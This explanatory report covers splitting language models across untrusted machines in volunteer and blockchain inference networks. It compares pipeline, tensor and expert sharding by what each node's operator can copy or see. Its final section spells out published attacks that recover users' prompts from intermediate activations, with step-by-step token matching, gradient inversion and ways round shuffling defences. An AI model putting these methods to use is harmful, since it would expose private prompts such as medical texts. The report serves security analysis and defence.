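# Sharding AI models across untrusted nodes in decentralized inference networks

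## How do volunteer and blockchain networks run a model on many people's machines?

Decentralized inference means running a trained AI model over the internet on computers that belong to many independent people and organisations, instead of in one company's data centre. The largest models do not fit in an ordinary machine's memory, so these networks split them. Each machine, or node, holds a part of the model called a shard, and the nodes pass intermediate results to one another. Volunteers run some of the networks without pay, while others pay contributors through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Whoever controls a node is its operator, and one operator may control several nodes.

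Networks split a model mainly because it is too large for one machine's memory. Some networks also claim that splitting protects secrets, because no single operator holds the whole model or sees the whole computation. Whether this is true depends on what each machine stores and receives.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has all the weights and the architecture (the plan of how they fit together) can run the model. BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project, has 176 billion weights, which take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

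Nearly all of those weights sit in a stack of layers, also called blocks. BLOOM has 70 of them. Before the first layer, an embedding table turns each token into a vector, which in BLOOM is a list of 14,336 numbers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an adjustment, then adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they depend on the prompt, while the weights are the same for every user.

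Layers also contain attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. Roughly, the key is a label that later tokens match against, and the value is the content they take from the token. Recomputing these for the whole text at every step would be slow, so machines keep them in a key-value cache, which gets large. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 9.6 gigabytes for one text of 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3.

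### One token's path through Petals

Researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities introduced Petals, a volunteer network, in 2022. It uses pipeline sharding, in which each node holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Other networks give each node a slice of every weight matrix, or some of the separate sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. In Petals, a node that holds layers is called a server, and the user's program is called the client.

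*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which the client splits the user's text into tokens and looks up their vectors in its own copy of the embedding table. It sends the vectors to the first server, which runs them through its layers, stores the keys and values, and returns the residual stream as it stands after its last layer. The next server continues from that result. When the last server has finished, the client computes the probabilities itself and picks the next token. The new token's vector then goes through the same servers, so each token of the answer requires one pass through the whole chain.

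The client converts the prompt into vectors and the model's output back into words, so no server receives the prompt as text. These two steps need less than 3% of BLOOM's weights. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Petals* that when he tried the public network in January 2023, the client downloaded 8 of the model's 352 gigabytes and worked as advertised.

Petals sends very little data between machines because it moves activations and leaves the weights in place. One token's activation vector in BLOOM takes up about 28 kilobytes at 16 bits, and Petals compresses it to half that. The usual alternative for someone with a single graphics card is offloading, which keeps the weights in slower memory and copies them to the card as needed. Even with BLOOM's weights cut to 8 bits, offloading moves 176 gigabytes per token, which takes 5.5 seconds on the best hardware the Petals developers considered.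 Sending activations instead makes Petals practical, but it also means that strangers' machines process numbers derived from the user's prompt.

### Choosing layers, finding a route, replacing a server

Petals servers coordinate through a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' machines, instead of a central scheduler. Each server measures its own network and processor speed, takes the lower figure as its throughput, and announces that figure in the table along with the layers it holds.

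A new server reads the directory and adds up, for each layer, the throughput of all the servers that hold it. Among the runs of consecutive layers that would fit in its memory, it picks the one containing the lowest total, breaking ties by the second-lowest total, and so on. For example, if a model has six layers with total throughputs of 50, 50, 20, 30, 80 and 80, and the new server has room for two, it takes the third and fourth. The third layer has the lowest throughput, and the fourth is the slower of its two neighbours. Servers repeat the check from time to time and move if doing so would raise the network's throughput by at least 20%.

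Borzunov and colleagues tested this rule in 2023 on 206 simulated machines that joined and left in daily cycles. Throughput mostly stayed within 10 to 15% of the best achievable. When servers picked their layers at random, the network usually could not assemble a complete model. The operator's own machine both measures speed and chooses the layers, which matters for secrecy.

The client pings candidate servers to measure the delay, adds the computing time each has announced, and looks for the quickest path from the model's first layer to its last. It keeps updating the path in the background.

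Volunteers switch off their machines without notice, and when a server disappears, its key-value cache is lost. The Petals client therefore keeps a record of everything it has sent to each stage. If a server fails, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the whole record, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache. In a test on a smaller BLOOM model, with each transfer between stages failing one time in a thousand, this method generated 1,024 tokens at 7.76 steps per second, compared with 0.48 for restarting from scratch after every failure. When there were no failures, the restart method was faster, at 15.5 steps per second compared with 10.7.

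The repair sends the replacement the activations for the entire text so far, including the part processed before it joined. A long session on an unreliable network can therefore expose the same material to several operators in turn.

### How fast it was, and whether it still runs

The most realistic 2022 benchmark ran BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America, some in university labs and some privately owned. The servers produced 0.83 tokens per second, while offloading could reach at most 0.18. Delay mattered far more than bandwidth. On 12 simulated servers, raising the round-trip time from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. The Petals project page later advertised up to 6 tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. *SwarmHarness* (2026), a paper on a different network, puts Petals' peak at over 800 active nodes, though that figure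 is second-hand.

These numbers are old. The last main release of Petals came out on 6 September 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals*, and the Python package index still listed that version as the newest in November 2026. Ecosyste.ms, an index of code repositories, dates the last change to the code to September 2024. Volunteers can keep running old software, so the public network may still be up, but there is no good public evidence that it still answers requests.

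*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026), a newer system with a public network that anyone can join, uses the same design. It can put layers 0 to 15 of a model on one node and layers 16 to 31 on the next, with activations passed between them. According to its README, Mesh LLM excludes nodes with a delay above 80 milliseconds from such splits, which is consistent with the Petals benchmarks.

### What a blockchain adds

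Petals never paid anyone, and its users did not have to contribute a machine. The developers saw early on that demand might exceed supply. *Petals* (2022) proposed that servers earn points, and that some of them deposit points as a pledge that their outputs were correct. Anyone who found a wrong output would collect the pledge if a trusted third party confirmed the error.

Blockchain networks add payments and penalties to the same idea. In *VeriLLM* (2025), for example, nodes put up collateral, known as stake, when they join. A scheduler assigns the work and records fingerprints of the intermediate results on the blockchain, and other nodes check the computation. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, then pay the nodes or take a penalty out of their stake. Other designs score the answers instead of checking the arithmetic because cryptographic proofs of correct inference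 still take a lot of computation for large models, as *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) explains. In that paper's design, a separate group of evaluator nodes rates each answer, and the ratings determine which nodes get paid.

Petals also let anybody connect, so the third addition, open registration, mainly changes the entry requirement. Anyone who posts the stake can join and earn money without proving who they are. The stake puts a price on each node, but it doesn't show whether two nodes belong to different people.

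Stake also deters only misbehavior that someone can detect. A node risks its deposit if it returns incorrect results, but it can copy its shard to another disk or log every activation that passes through and still collect its fee, because its results remain correct.

### Secret weights, secret prompts, correct outputs

"Privacy" and "security" in this field cover at least three separate aims. A model's owner may want to keep the weights secret from the people whose machines run the model. Users may want to keep their prompts and the answers secret from those same people. Users also want correct outputs, meaning that the promised model did the computation and nobody altered the result.

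A design can keep the model's weights secret, keep prompts private, or ensure that the computation is correct without doing the other two. A company that serves its model from its own data centre keeps the weights from its customers, but it can read their prompts, and they have to trust it about which model answered. Someone who runs an open model at home has private prompts and a trustworthy computation, but the weights aren't secret. *VeriLLM* aims for correct outputs, and secrecy is not among its three stated objectives. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds user anonymity, which is useful but means hiding who sent a prompt, not what it says.

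Checking for wrong answers can conflict with protecting users' privacy. One safeguard that Borzunov and colleagues suggested in 2023 was to send the same request through several separate chains of servers and compare the answers. This makes a wrong answer easier to catch, but it also means that more operators handle the user's data.

The Petals papers warn that servers holding a model's first layers can use the data they receive to recover the user's text. An older Petals README asked people not to send sensitive data through the public network, since other participants could recover inputs and outputs or tamper with them. The developers recommended using a private network of trusted machines instead, and left cryptographic and hardware protections to future work.

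The advice has changed little in four years. In a July 2026 Hacker News thread about Mesh LLM (tionis, 2026), a user asked how the system handled privacy and malicious participants. The contributor who wrote its model-splitting engine replied that these were "very tough problems we don't have a good answer for yet", and pointed to private networks of trusted peers.

### Who the attacker might be

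A curious operator runs the software as intended but copies the shard and all the data that passes through the machine to study later. From the outside, this operator looks the same as an honest one. A dishonest operator breaks the protocol, for instance by returning false results, skipping the computation to save money, or misreporting the machine's speed. Payment makes cheating more tempting, as Petals' developers noted when they first proposed rewards.

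Operators collude when they pool what they hold or see. Even if no operator has the whole model, a group of them could together. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many nodes under different names, and so can gather the same shards without having to recruit other operators or rely on them to keep it secret.

Petals' developers assumed that many independent parties ran the servers. Their published design includes no check for this, and a few parties can be enough to hold a whole model. In their fastest networked benchmark for BLOOM, three servers with one large graphics card each held all 70 layers. If those weights had been secret, three cooperating operators, or one person with three cards, would have had every layer.

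Petals served open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the 2022 Petals paper says that everything on the network was already openly available. Some models, such as Llama, required users to request access from Meta first, but a volunteer who completed this licensing step could download the entire model, not only the layers they served. On such a network, splitting the model protects no secret weights, and a thief gains nothing by stealing a shard.

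Open weights leave only the prompts to protect, and they also help an attacker, who knows exactly which computation produced the activations they receive. Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* accordingly defines private inference as keeping the user's input from whoever runs the model. Weight secrecy matters in only two situations. The smaller concern is users who adapt an open model to their own purposes. Petals has the client store those extra trained weights, so the servers never need a copy, although some methods send learned values to them along with the activations. The larger concern is a network that serves a model whose owner has never published it, because each shard then puts part of the secret weights on a stranger's disk.

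## What does one operator see when a model is split by layers, matrices or experts?

A network can split a model by layers, as Petals does, by matrices, or by the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The choice determines which weights an operator can copy and which activations reach the operator's machine. In all three cases, the node holds its share of the weights unencrypted in memory because it has to multiply by them, so the operator can read them.

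### What there is to divide

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention has several heads, each of which makes its own comparison between a token and earlier tokens. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Almost all of a layer's weights are in the matrices of these two parts.

Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 makes a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers, a feed-forward width of 28,672, and 64 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives a formula for counting the weights in models of this design. For one ordinary layer it comes to

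2d² + 2dk + 3dh + 2d

where d is the vector width, h the feed-forward width, and k the combined width of the keys, here 8,192 × 8/64 = 1,024. The first two terms count the attention matrices, about 151 million weights. The term 3dh counts the three feed-forward matrices, about 705 million, and 2d is a small allowance for the steps that rescale the vector. One layer therefore has about 0.856 billion weights, and 80 layers have 68.5 billion. The embedding table and the output table, with one row of 8,192 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens, add 2.1 billion between them. The total is 70.6 billion.

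### A block of whole layers

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, write a pipeline of S stages as a chain of functions:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ), for i = 1, …, S

Node i stores the weights θᵢ, receives the activations Xᵢ₋₁ and sends on Xᵢ. It exchanges data only with the stages next to it.

Suppose eight nodes each hold ten layers of Llama 3. One node then stores 8.56 billion weights, or 12% of the model, which take 17 gigabytes at 16 bits each. For every token of the prompt and the answer, it receives one vector of 8,192 numbers (about 16 kilobytes), runs it through the ten layers and sends out a vector of the same size. It also keeps the keys and values for its own layers, about 41 kilobytes per token, until the session ends.

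The operator has complete matrices in plain form, which standard software can load, run on any input and train further. Their shapes also reveal the vector width, the number of heads and the feed-forward width. Models of this kind normally repeat one layer design, so the operator learns most of the architecture of the other 70 layers, but not their weights.

Long and colleagues assign nodes to stages at random without telling them which stage they serve. A node serving the first stage could probably tell anyway, because a given token would arrive as the same vector every time.

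The operator of a pipeline node learns rather little about other people's layers from ordinary traffic. The operator sees the output of the earlier stages but not their input, and never sees what the later stages produce. An operator who is also a customer can get both if the network routes their prompts through their own node. They can then match each prompt to the activations that reach the node from the earlier stages, and match the activations they send on to the answer that the later stages produce.

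A Petals customer can see the model's internal activations without running a node. The client records what it sends to each stage, and *Petals* presents access to these activations as a feature for researchers. This is harmless when the weights are public. But if a network with secret weights copied the design, every customer would get examples of each stage's inputs and outputs, which anyone trying to rebuild missing layers could use as training data.

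### A slice of every matrix

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, set out the usual form of tensor sharding, for training models on NVIDIA's graphics cards. Let X hold the activations entering a feed-forward network, with one row per token. A and B are the network's two weight matrices, and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The whole computation is

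Z = f(XA)B

To divide it between two nodes, cut A into a left half A₁ and a right half A₂, and cut B into a top half B₁ and a bottom half B₂. The nodes compute

Y₁ = f(XA₁) and Y₂ = f(XA₂)

and the result is

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

Splitting A by columns works because each node gets complete entries of XA and can apply f to them immediately. If the nodes split A by rows instead, each would have only part of the sum for every entry. f(X₁A₁ + X₂A₂) generally differs from f(X₁A₁) + f(X₂A₂), so the nodes would need an additional exchange of results before applying f. Llama 3 has two matrices in place of A, and the nodes split both by columns.

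Both nodes need all of X, because A₁ and A₂ each have as many rows as A. Each node's product YᵢBᵢ is as wide as the final answer but is only one part of the sum. The nodes therefore perform an all-reduce, an exchange that gives every node the total. Each then adds Z to its own copy of the residual stream. Shoeybi and colleagues duplicated this last step on every device to avoid doing it once and sending out the result. So after each exchange every node has the complete activations, which it needs as input for its next slice. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) counts this as a drawback of the method, though because of memory use.

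Attention works in much the same way. Each device takes a subset of the heads (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026), and the devices add up their results at the end. That makes two all-reduces per layer, or 160 for each pass through Llama 3.

In an eight-way split of that model, one node has 8 of the 64 heads, one of the 8 sets of keys and values, and 3,584 of the 28,672 feed-forward columns in each of the 80 layers. Including its eighth of the two token tables, it stores 8.8 billion weights, or 12.5% of the model. That is almost exactly as much as the pipeline node stores, but the tensor node cannot run a single layer by itself. However, its operator sees the full residual stream at every depth of the model, while the pipeline node's operator sees it across only ten layers.

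The exchanges also reveal something about the other nodes' weights. *SiFAR* (2026) describes a version in which every graphics card fetches all its peers' partial results and adds them itself. For every token in every layer, a node then has both the input X and a peer's output Y₂B₂, which together show how the peer's slice behaves on that input. With only two nodes, delivering just the total would hide nothing, since either node can subtract its own part to get the other's.

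In the eight-way split, a peer's slice of the last feed-forward matrix has 3,584 rows, so all its outputs in that layer lie in a subspace of at most 3,584 dimensions within the 8,192-dimensional space of the vectors. An operator who logs these outputs for several thousand varied tokens can compute that subspace up to rounding error. This constrains weights the operator has never held, though it doesn't reveal the matrix itself.

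Some tensor splits don't leave a full copy of the activations on each machine. *An Efficient 2D Method for Training Super-Large Deep Learning Models* (2021) proposes splitting along two dimensions to save memory. In the grid layout that *Dive into Big Model Training* explains, machines broadcast blocks of activations along the rows and blocks of weights down the columns. Each machine stores less at any moment, but it keeps receiving other machines' activations and weights, so this split looks worse for secrecy than the ordinary one.

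### Some of the experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token and sets how much each one's output counts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the full configuration of a large open-weight model of this type. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and uses vectors of 7,168 numbers. Each layer has 384 routed experts of width 3,072, six of which process each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, and each token uses 49 billion of them.

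Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, about 66 million in total. The 384 routed experts in one layer have 25.4 billion weights, and those in all 61 layers have 1.55 trillion, or 97% of the rounded total. The 49 billion figure allows a closer estimate. Six experts in each of 61 layers account for 24 billion of it, leaving about 25 billion for everything outside the routed experts, so the routed experts hold about 98% of the model's weights.

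If 384 nodes each hold one routed expert from every layer, a node stores 4 billion weights, a quarter of one percent of the model. DeepSeek keeps these experts at 4 bits per weight, so they fit in 2 gigabytes. Whenever the router picks one of the node's experts for a token, the node receives the token's full-width vector, runs it through the expert's three matrices and returns another full-width vector. It receives nothing when the router picks only experts on other nodes.

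Splitting by experts gives each operator the smallest shard and the narrowest view of the three. If the load were even, each expert would receive one token in 64. A node with one expert in each of 61 layers would then see about 62% of all tokens at least once, if the routing choices in different layers were independent. Real choices are neither even nor independent, so the share will differ from node to node.

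Some machine also has to run the remaining 25 billion weights, which include attention, the routers and the shared experts. A single node could hold all of them at 8 bits in about 25 gigabytes. Its operator would have under 2% of the weights but would see every token's activations in every layer, which experts the router picked, and what each of them returned. The operator could therefore collect example inputs and outputs for every expert, each of which is a fairly small network. If these weights were split by layer across several nodes, each node's operator would see the same information, but only for that node's layers.

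### What the choice of experts gives away

Even without the activations, the list of chosen experts reveals information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover text from that list alone. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers, each of which picks four of its 32 experts for each token. They recorded the choices and trained two decoders to reconstruct the text from them.

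A decoder that looked at one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly, and one that looked at 32 tokens together, using their context, identified 91.2%. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random ones lowered the accuracy but did not eliminate the leak. Nuriyev and Kulp list distributed inference among the settings at risk, because a host that runs some of the layers or experts sees some of the choices.

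Nuriyev and Kulp's main result assumes an attacker who knows which experts were chosen in all 24 layers. In an expert-sharded network, whoever runs the routers has this information. A node with one expert per layer learns only whether its own experts were chosen, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure how much text an attacker could recover from such a partial record. They also did not establish how well the attack works on texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

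DeepSeek-V4 leaks information about tokens more directly in its first three layers, where it ignores context and picks experts by the token's identity. The documentation of FlashInfer, a library of code for graphics cards, describes a routine for these layers that takes token numbers as input and looks up the experts in a fixed table. NVIDIA's documentation describes the same table, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the table spreads tokens roughly evenly across experts, each expert in those layers serves about 2,000 of the 128,000 possible tokens, so a node that receives a vector for one of these experts can rule out all the other tokens.

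The node that does the routing needs the token IDs, which anyone with a copy of the tokenizer can turn back into text. Petals' arrangement of sending servers only vectors therefore doesn't work here. A client could do the lookup and send the six expert IDs instead, but these would most likely still identify the token, because there are about 4 trillion ways to choose six experts from 384.

### The two token tables

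The embedding and output tables make up only 3% of the weights in Llama 3, but they are important because they translate between text and vectors. The operator of the first stage can recover the prompt by comparing each incoming vector with the rows of the embedding table. The operator of the last stage can use the output table to compute next-token probabilities and follow the answer as the model writes it. On a network that serves open-weight models, every operator can download both tables. Operators of the middle stages have to do more work to recover text from activations.

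If the weights are secret, somebody still has to hold the tables. Giving them to every user, as Petals does, would make this 3% of a secret model public. Placing them on a node hides them from users but lets that node's operator read the conversation. Splitting the tables across nodes doesn't help much. Shoeybi and colleagues divide the embedding table by vocabulary, which would put 16,032 tokens on each node in an eight-way split of Llama 3, but a node has to know a token's number to tell whether it holds that token. The model's owner could also run both ends of the model on its own computers. This would keep both tables off the nodes, but the owner would see the text and have to take part in producing every token.

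### Fewer bits per weight, more layers per node

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so one operator can hold a larger share of the model. A layer of Llama 3 takes 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold four layers, ignoring the cache. At 8 bits it can hold nine, and at 4 bits eighteen, which is 22% of the model. Holding all the layers takes at least twenty such cards at 16 bits, nine at 8 bits and five at 4 bits. *Petals* similarly reports that going from 16 to 8 bits halved the number of 8-gigabyte machines needed for BLOOM, from 44 to 22.

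Rounding the weights to fewer bits does little harm to the operator's copy. *Petals* reports that across three standard benchmarks, BLOOM's average accuracy was 70.1% at 16 bits and 70.3% at 8, while that of Meta's OPT-175B went from 75.3% to 74.9%. DeepSeek-V4's routed experts already run at 4 bits, so an operator who copies a shard gets the same weights that the network uses to serve customers.

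### Why networks over the internet use whole layers

Pipeline sharding is usual on the internet because it adds less network delay than tensor sharding. Assuming a one-way delay of 50 milliseconds, which matches the slower of the network settings in the Petals benchmarks, a pipeline with eight stages adds 0.45 seconds of delay per token, because the data makes nine trips, including those from and to the client. Tensor sharding needs 160 exchanges per token, and each must finish before the next computation can start, so the delays total at least 8 seconds.

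The amount of data differs even more. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) puts the size of an all-reduce at 8 kibibytes per token for a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it would be 16 kibibytes for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, whose vectors are twice as long. A tensor node that fetches this from seven peers 160 times receives 18 megabytes per token. A pipeline node receives 16 kilobytes, or twice that in vLLM, a widely used serving program that sends two vectors between stages. For a 1,000-token prompt over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the pipeline node takes one to three seconds to receive its data and the tensor node takes about 25 minutes. The tensor nodes can reduce the volume by passing sums around a ring, but then each exchange takes several trips in succession.

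Inside a data centre, by contrast, tensor splitting is faster than pipelining. In *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), a pure eight-way tensor split produced its first token after 70 milliseconds, while the other configurations took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. All eight processors work on the same token at once, whereas pipeline stages wait for one another. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) concludes that tensor sharding belongs within single machines or other closely connected hardware. Its internet system, BloomBee, uses a pipeline and is meant for offline jobs, where no user is waiting for the next word.

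Network delay also slows expert sharding. Every layer requires one trip out to the experts and one back, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 122 trips per token, or 6.1 seconds at the same delay. A pipeline with one layer per node would take about half as long. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to overlap communication with computation, but by its formula a link of 100 megabits per second could keep up with only 77 billion operations per second, and consumer graphics cards are hundreds of times faster. The pipeline also has to send a lot of data, about 57 kilobytes per token from each stage to the next at 16-bit precision, because the model's residual stream is four times the usual width.

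Fewer, larger stages also reduce delay, so the scheduler in *Parallax* (2025), another decentralized system, looks for the smallest number of stages per pipeline. This makes the model harder to keep secret, because each operator holds more of it and fewer operators have to cooperate to assemble all of it.

The table compares one node in each of the worked examples.

| | Pipeline: 10 of Llama 3's 80 layers | Tensor: one of eight slices of Llama 3 | Expert: one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 384 routed experts in each layer |
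|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 8.6 billion (12%), as complete layers | 8.8 billion (12.5%), an eighth of every large matrix | 4 billion (about 0.25%), as complete experts |
| Receives | One full vector per token | Partial results from seven peers, 160 times per token | A full vector for each token routed to it |
| Computes | Ten whole layers | Its heads and feed-forward columns in all 80 layers | Its experts' outputs |
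| Sends | One full vector per token | Its partial results, 160 times per token | One full vector per token and expert |
| Activations seen | Every token, within ten layers | Every token, at every depth | Some tokens, at some depths |
| Can infer about the rest | Layer design; more if the operator is also a customer | Layer design and depth; examples of how peers' slices behave | Expert design; a partial record of routing |
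| Least delay per token, at 50 ms one way | 0.45 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

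## Can an operator read users' prompts from the numbers that pass through?

An operator can usually read users' prompts on a network that serves an open-weight model. Petals' developers warned about this risk from servers that hold the first layers, but researchers have since recovered prompts almost word for word from activations deep inside a model. Answers are exposed too, because each new token goes back through the same layers. *From Prompts to Responses* reports leaks of both prompts and answers when a model is split between the user's machine and someone else's.

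### Why different prompts produce different activations

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, and the vector is far larger than necessary to identify the token. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the vector takes up 131,072 bits, while 17 bits are enough to identify any of the model's 128,256 tokens.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts produce different activations, except in models with weights that have zero probability of arising. The proof covers only sequences of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers can turn different arbitrary input vectors into the same output, so an attacker who searches among vectors outside the embedding table may find a false match. The proof also doesn't establish how far apart two prompts' activations are in practice,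 and rounding errors would hide tiny differences.

### Testing one token at a time

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, found that the differences are easily large enough to exploit. Because a token draws only on the tokens before it, the first token's activations depend on that token alone, the second's on the first two tokens, and so on. Suppose an operator holds layers 41 to 50 of an open-weight model. The operator downloads layers 1 to 40 and then works through the prompt in order:

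1. Run every token in the vocabulary through layers 1 to 40 as a one-token prompt. Keep the token whose output is closest to the first vector that arrived from the network.
2. Put that token in first place, try every token in second place, and keep the one closest to the second vector.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, as in Google's Gemma 2, recovering a 50-token prompt one token at a time takes at most 12.8 million trials, compared with about 10²⁷⁰ for testing whole prompts. Thomas and colleagues also had a language model suggest likely next tokens and tried those first, which cut the average number of candidates per position to about 100. Recovering a 50-token prompt this way took around two minutes. Graphics cards do not always round identically, so the attack accepts any candidate whose distance from the target falls below a threshold.

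*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), by the same group, reports tests of 1,000 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at six depths, from layer 1 to layer 26. The attack recovered every Gemma prompt perfectly at every depth. For Llama, it recovered all of them up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few errors mostly involved odd formatting or accidentally repeated words. These prompts had at most 50 tokens, but the attack worked about as well in smaller trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens.

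### A 4,112-token medical prompt

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prompts with an attack that recovers all the tokens together. The attacker starts with a placeholder vector for each token, runs these vectors through the known layers and compares the result with the activations it received. It then uses gradients to adjust the vectors and reduce the difference. After thousands of these steps, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest token in the embedding table.

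In deeper layers, the gradients grew so large that the search failed. Dong and colleagues solved this by writing each placeholder as a mixture of fixed directions (4,096 in Llama-3-8B) and adjusting the proportions. They recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the 16th of that model's 32 layers, with a token F1 of 86.88 out of 100. This score combines the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered with the share of its output that was correct. A typical mistake in another example was "boyfriend" for "friend".

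The attack also worked on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, with an F1 of 88 on descriptions of mental-health problems, although it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the small model. It worked even better on Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, where it recovered 64% of the long prompts in one set of coding problems without error.

On short prompts to Llama 2, the share of perfect recoveries fell from 53% at layer 2 to 4% at the last layer. The drop probably comes from the search method more than from any loss of information, since token-by-token matching worked almost perfectly in late layers of other models. At two minutes per 50 tokens, token-by-token matching would need just under three hours for the medical prompt, or longer if each trial slows down as the text grows.

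Researchers are still developing gradient-based attacks. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) uses only what a server receives in normal operation, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the last layer. Like the attacks above, both attacks need the model's weights, because the attacker has to run candidate inputs through the layers before the one under attack.

### When the earlier layers are secret

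An operator who lacks the earlier layers cannot test candidate prompts, but can still learn from examples. Dong and colleagues trained T5, a small model of the kind used for translation, to turn activations into text, using pairs of prompts and the activations they produced. An operator who is also a customer may be able to collect such pairs.

Fewer than 10,000 general-purpose prompts were enough to train a useful decoder for Llama 3.3 70B. It reached an F1 of 91 on mental-health descriptions but only 60 on coding problems, which were less like the training data. It recovered only 2% of the mental-health descriptions perfectly. The decoder can also leave out whole sentences, and an attacker without the weights cannot check a recovered prompt by rerunning it. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also considers a weaker attacker, who can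 send only a few queries and has no other data to train on.

Many private models are modified versions of open ones, which helps the attacker. Dong and colleagues could use the activations to identify almost perfectly which open model a private one came from. Adapting the open model to imitate the private one and then running the gradient attack worked poorly, with an F1 of 43 at best. The trained decoder worked better despite the mismatch between models. After training on activations from Llama 3.1, it scored 79 on mental-health texts processed by Llama 3.

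Keeping the embedding table secret does not protect prompts from the operator of a first stage that receives the token vectors directly, because each token always has the same vector. An operator who is also a customer could send every token in Llama 3's vocabulary in 129 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, record the vectors in a table, and use it to read other users' prompts.

### Keeping the first layers on the user's machine

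One defence is for the user's program to run the first few layers itself and send out only the result. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this against a small decoder, which identified about 59% of tokens when the user's program ran two layers, 44% with four and 35% with eight. The paper calls these figures a lower bound because the decoder had only about 880 training samples and processed each vector without using the surrounding tokens.

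When the weights are public, the protection is much weaker than these figures suggest, because the attacker can download the user's layers and run the matching attack. The defence also takes a lot of memory on the user's machine, since eight layers of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. Users could retrain their local layers and keep the new weights private, but the decoder also worked when moved from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3, which suggests that small changes would not be enough. This defence also gives every user some of the model's weights, which is a problem if they are meant to be secret.

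### Shuffling the numbers and adding noise

Several schemes shuffle the activations before an untrusted machine sees them. Their designers argued that there are far too many possible orders for an attacker to try. One, *PermLLM* (2024), took three seconds per token on a model with 6 billion weights. Its developers acknowledged that its security depends on a non-standard assumption about shuffling.

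Thomas and colleagues got around the shuffling without searching through the possible orders. If a scheme rearranges the numbers within a vector, the attacker sorts both the candidate and the target before comparing them. If it rearranges the tokens, the attacker looks for the vector that depends on only one token, then the vector that depends on that token and one more, and so on. Against both kinds of shuffling together, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly, depending on the model and layer. It broke PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur. The result is relevant to networks in use because the blockchain network Nesa also claims to hide prompts by transforming the data that its nodes process.

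Thomas and colleagues then tried to disrupt the attack on Gemma-2-2B by adding random noise to the token vectors, putting a random vector before the prompt, or storing the weights with fewer bits. The table gives the attack's best recovery at any of the six depths, measured as text similarity, where 1.00 is a perfect copy. The last column gives the model's score on a general benchmark, where small differences are due to chance.

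| Change | Recovery, no shuffling | Recovery, both kinds of shuffling | Model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of size 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
| Noise of size 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

Adding noise alone did little to stop this attack, even at a level that ruined the model. Combining a small amount of noise with shuffling stopped the attack without measurably reducing performance, and is the most promising result in the table. Thomas and colleagues caution that an improved attack might still defeat the combination.

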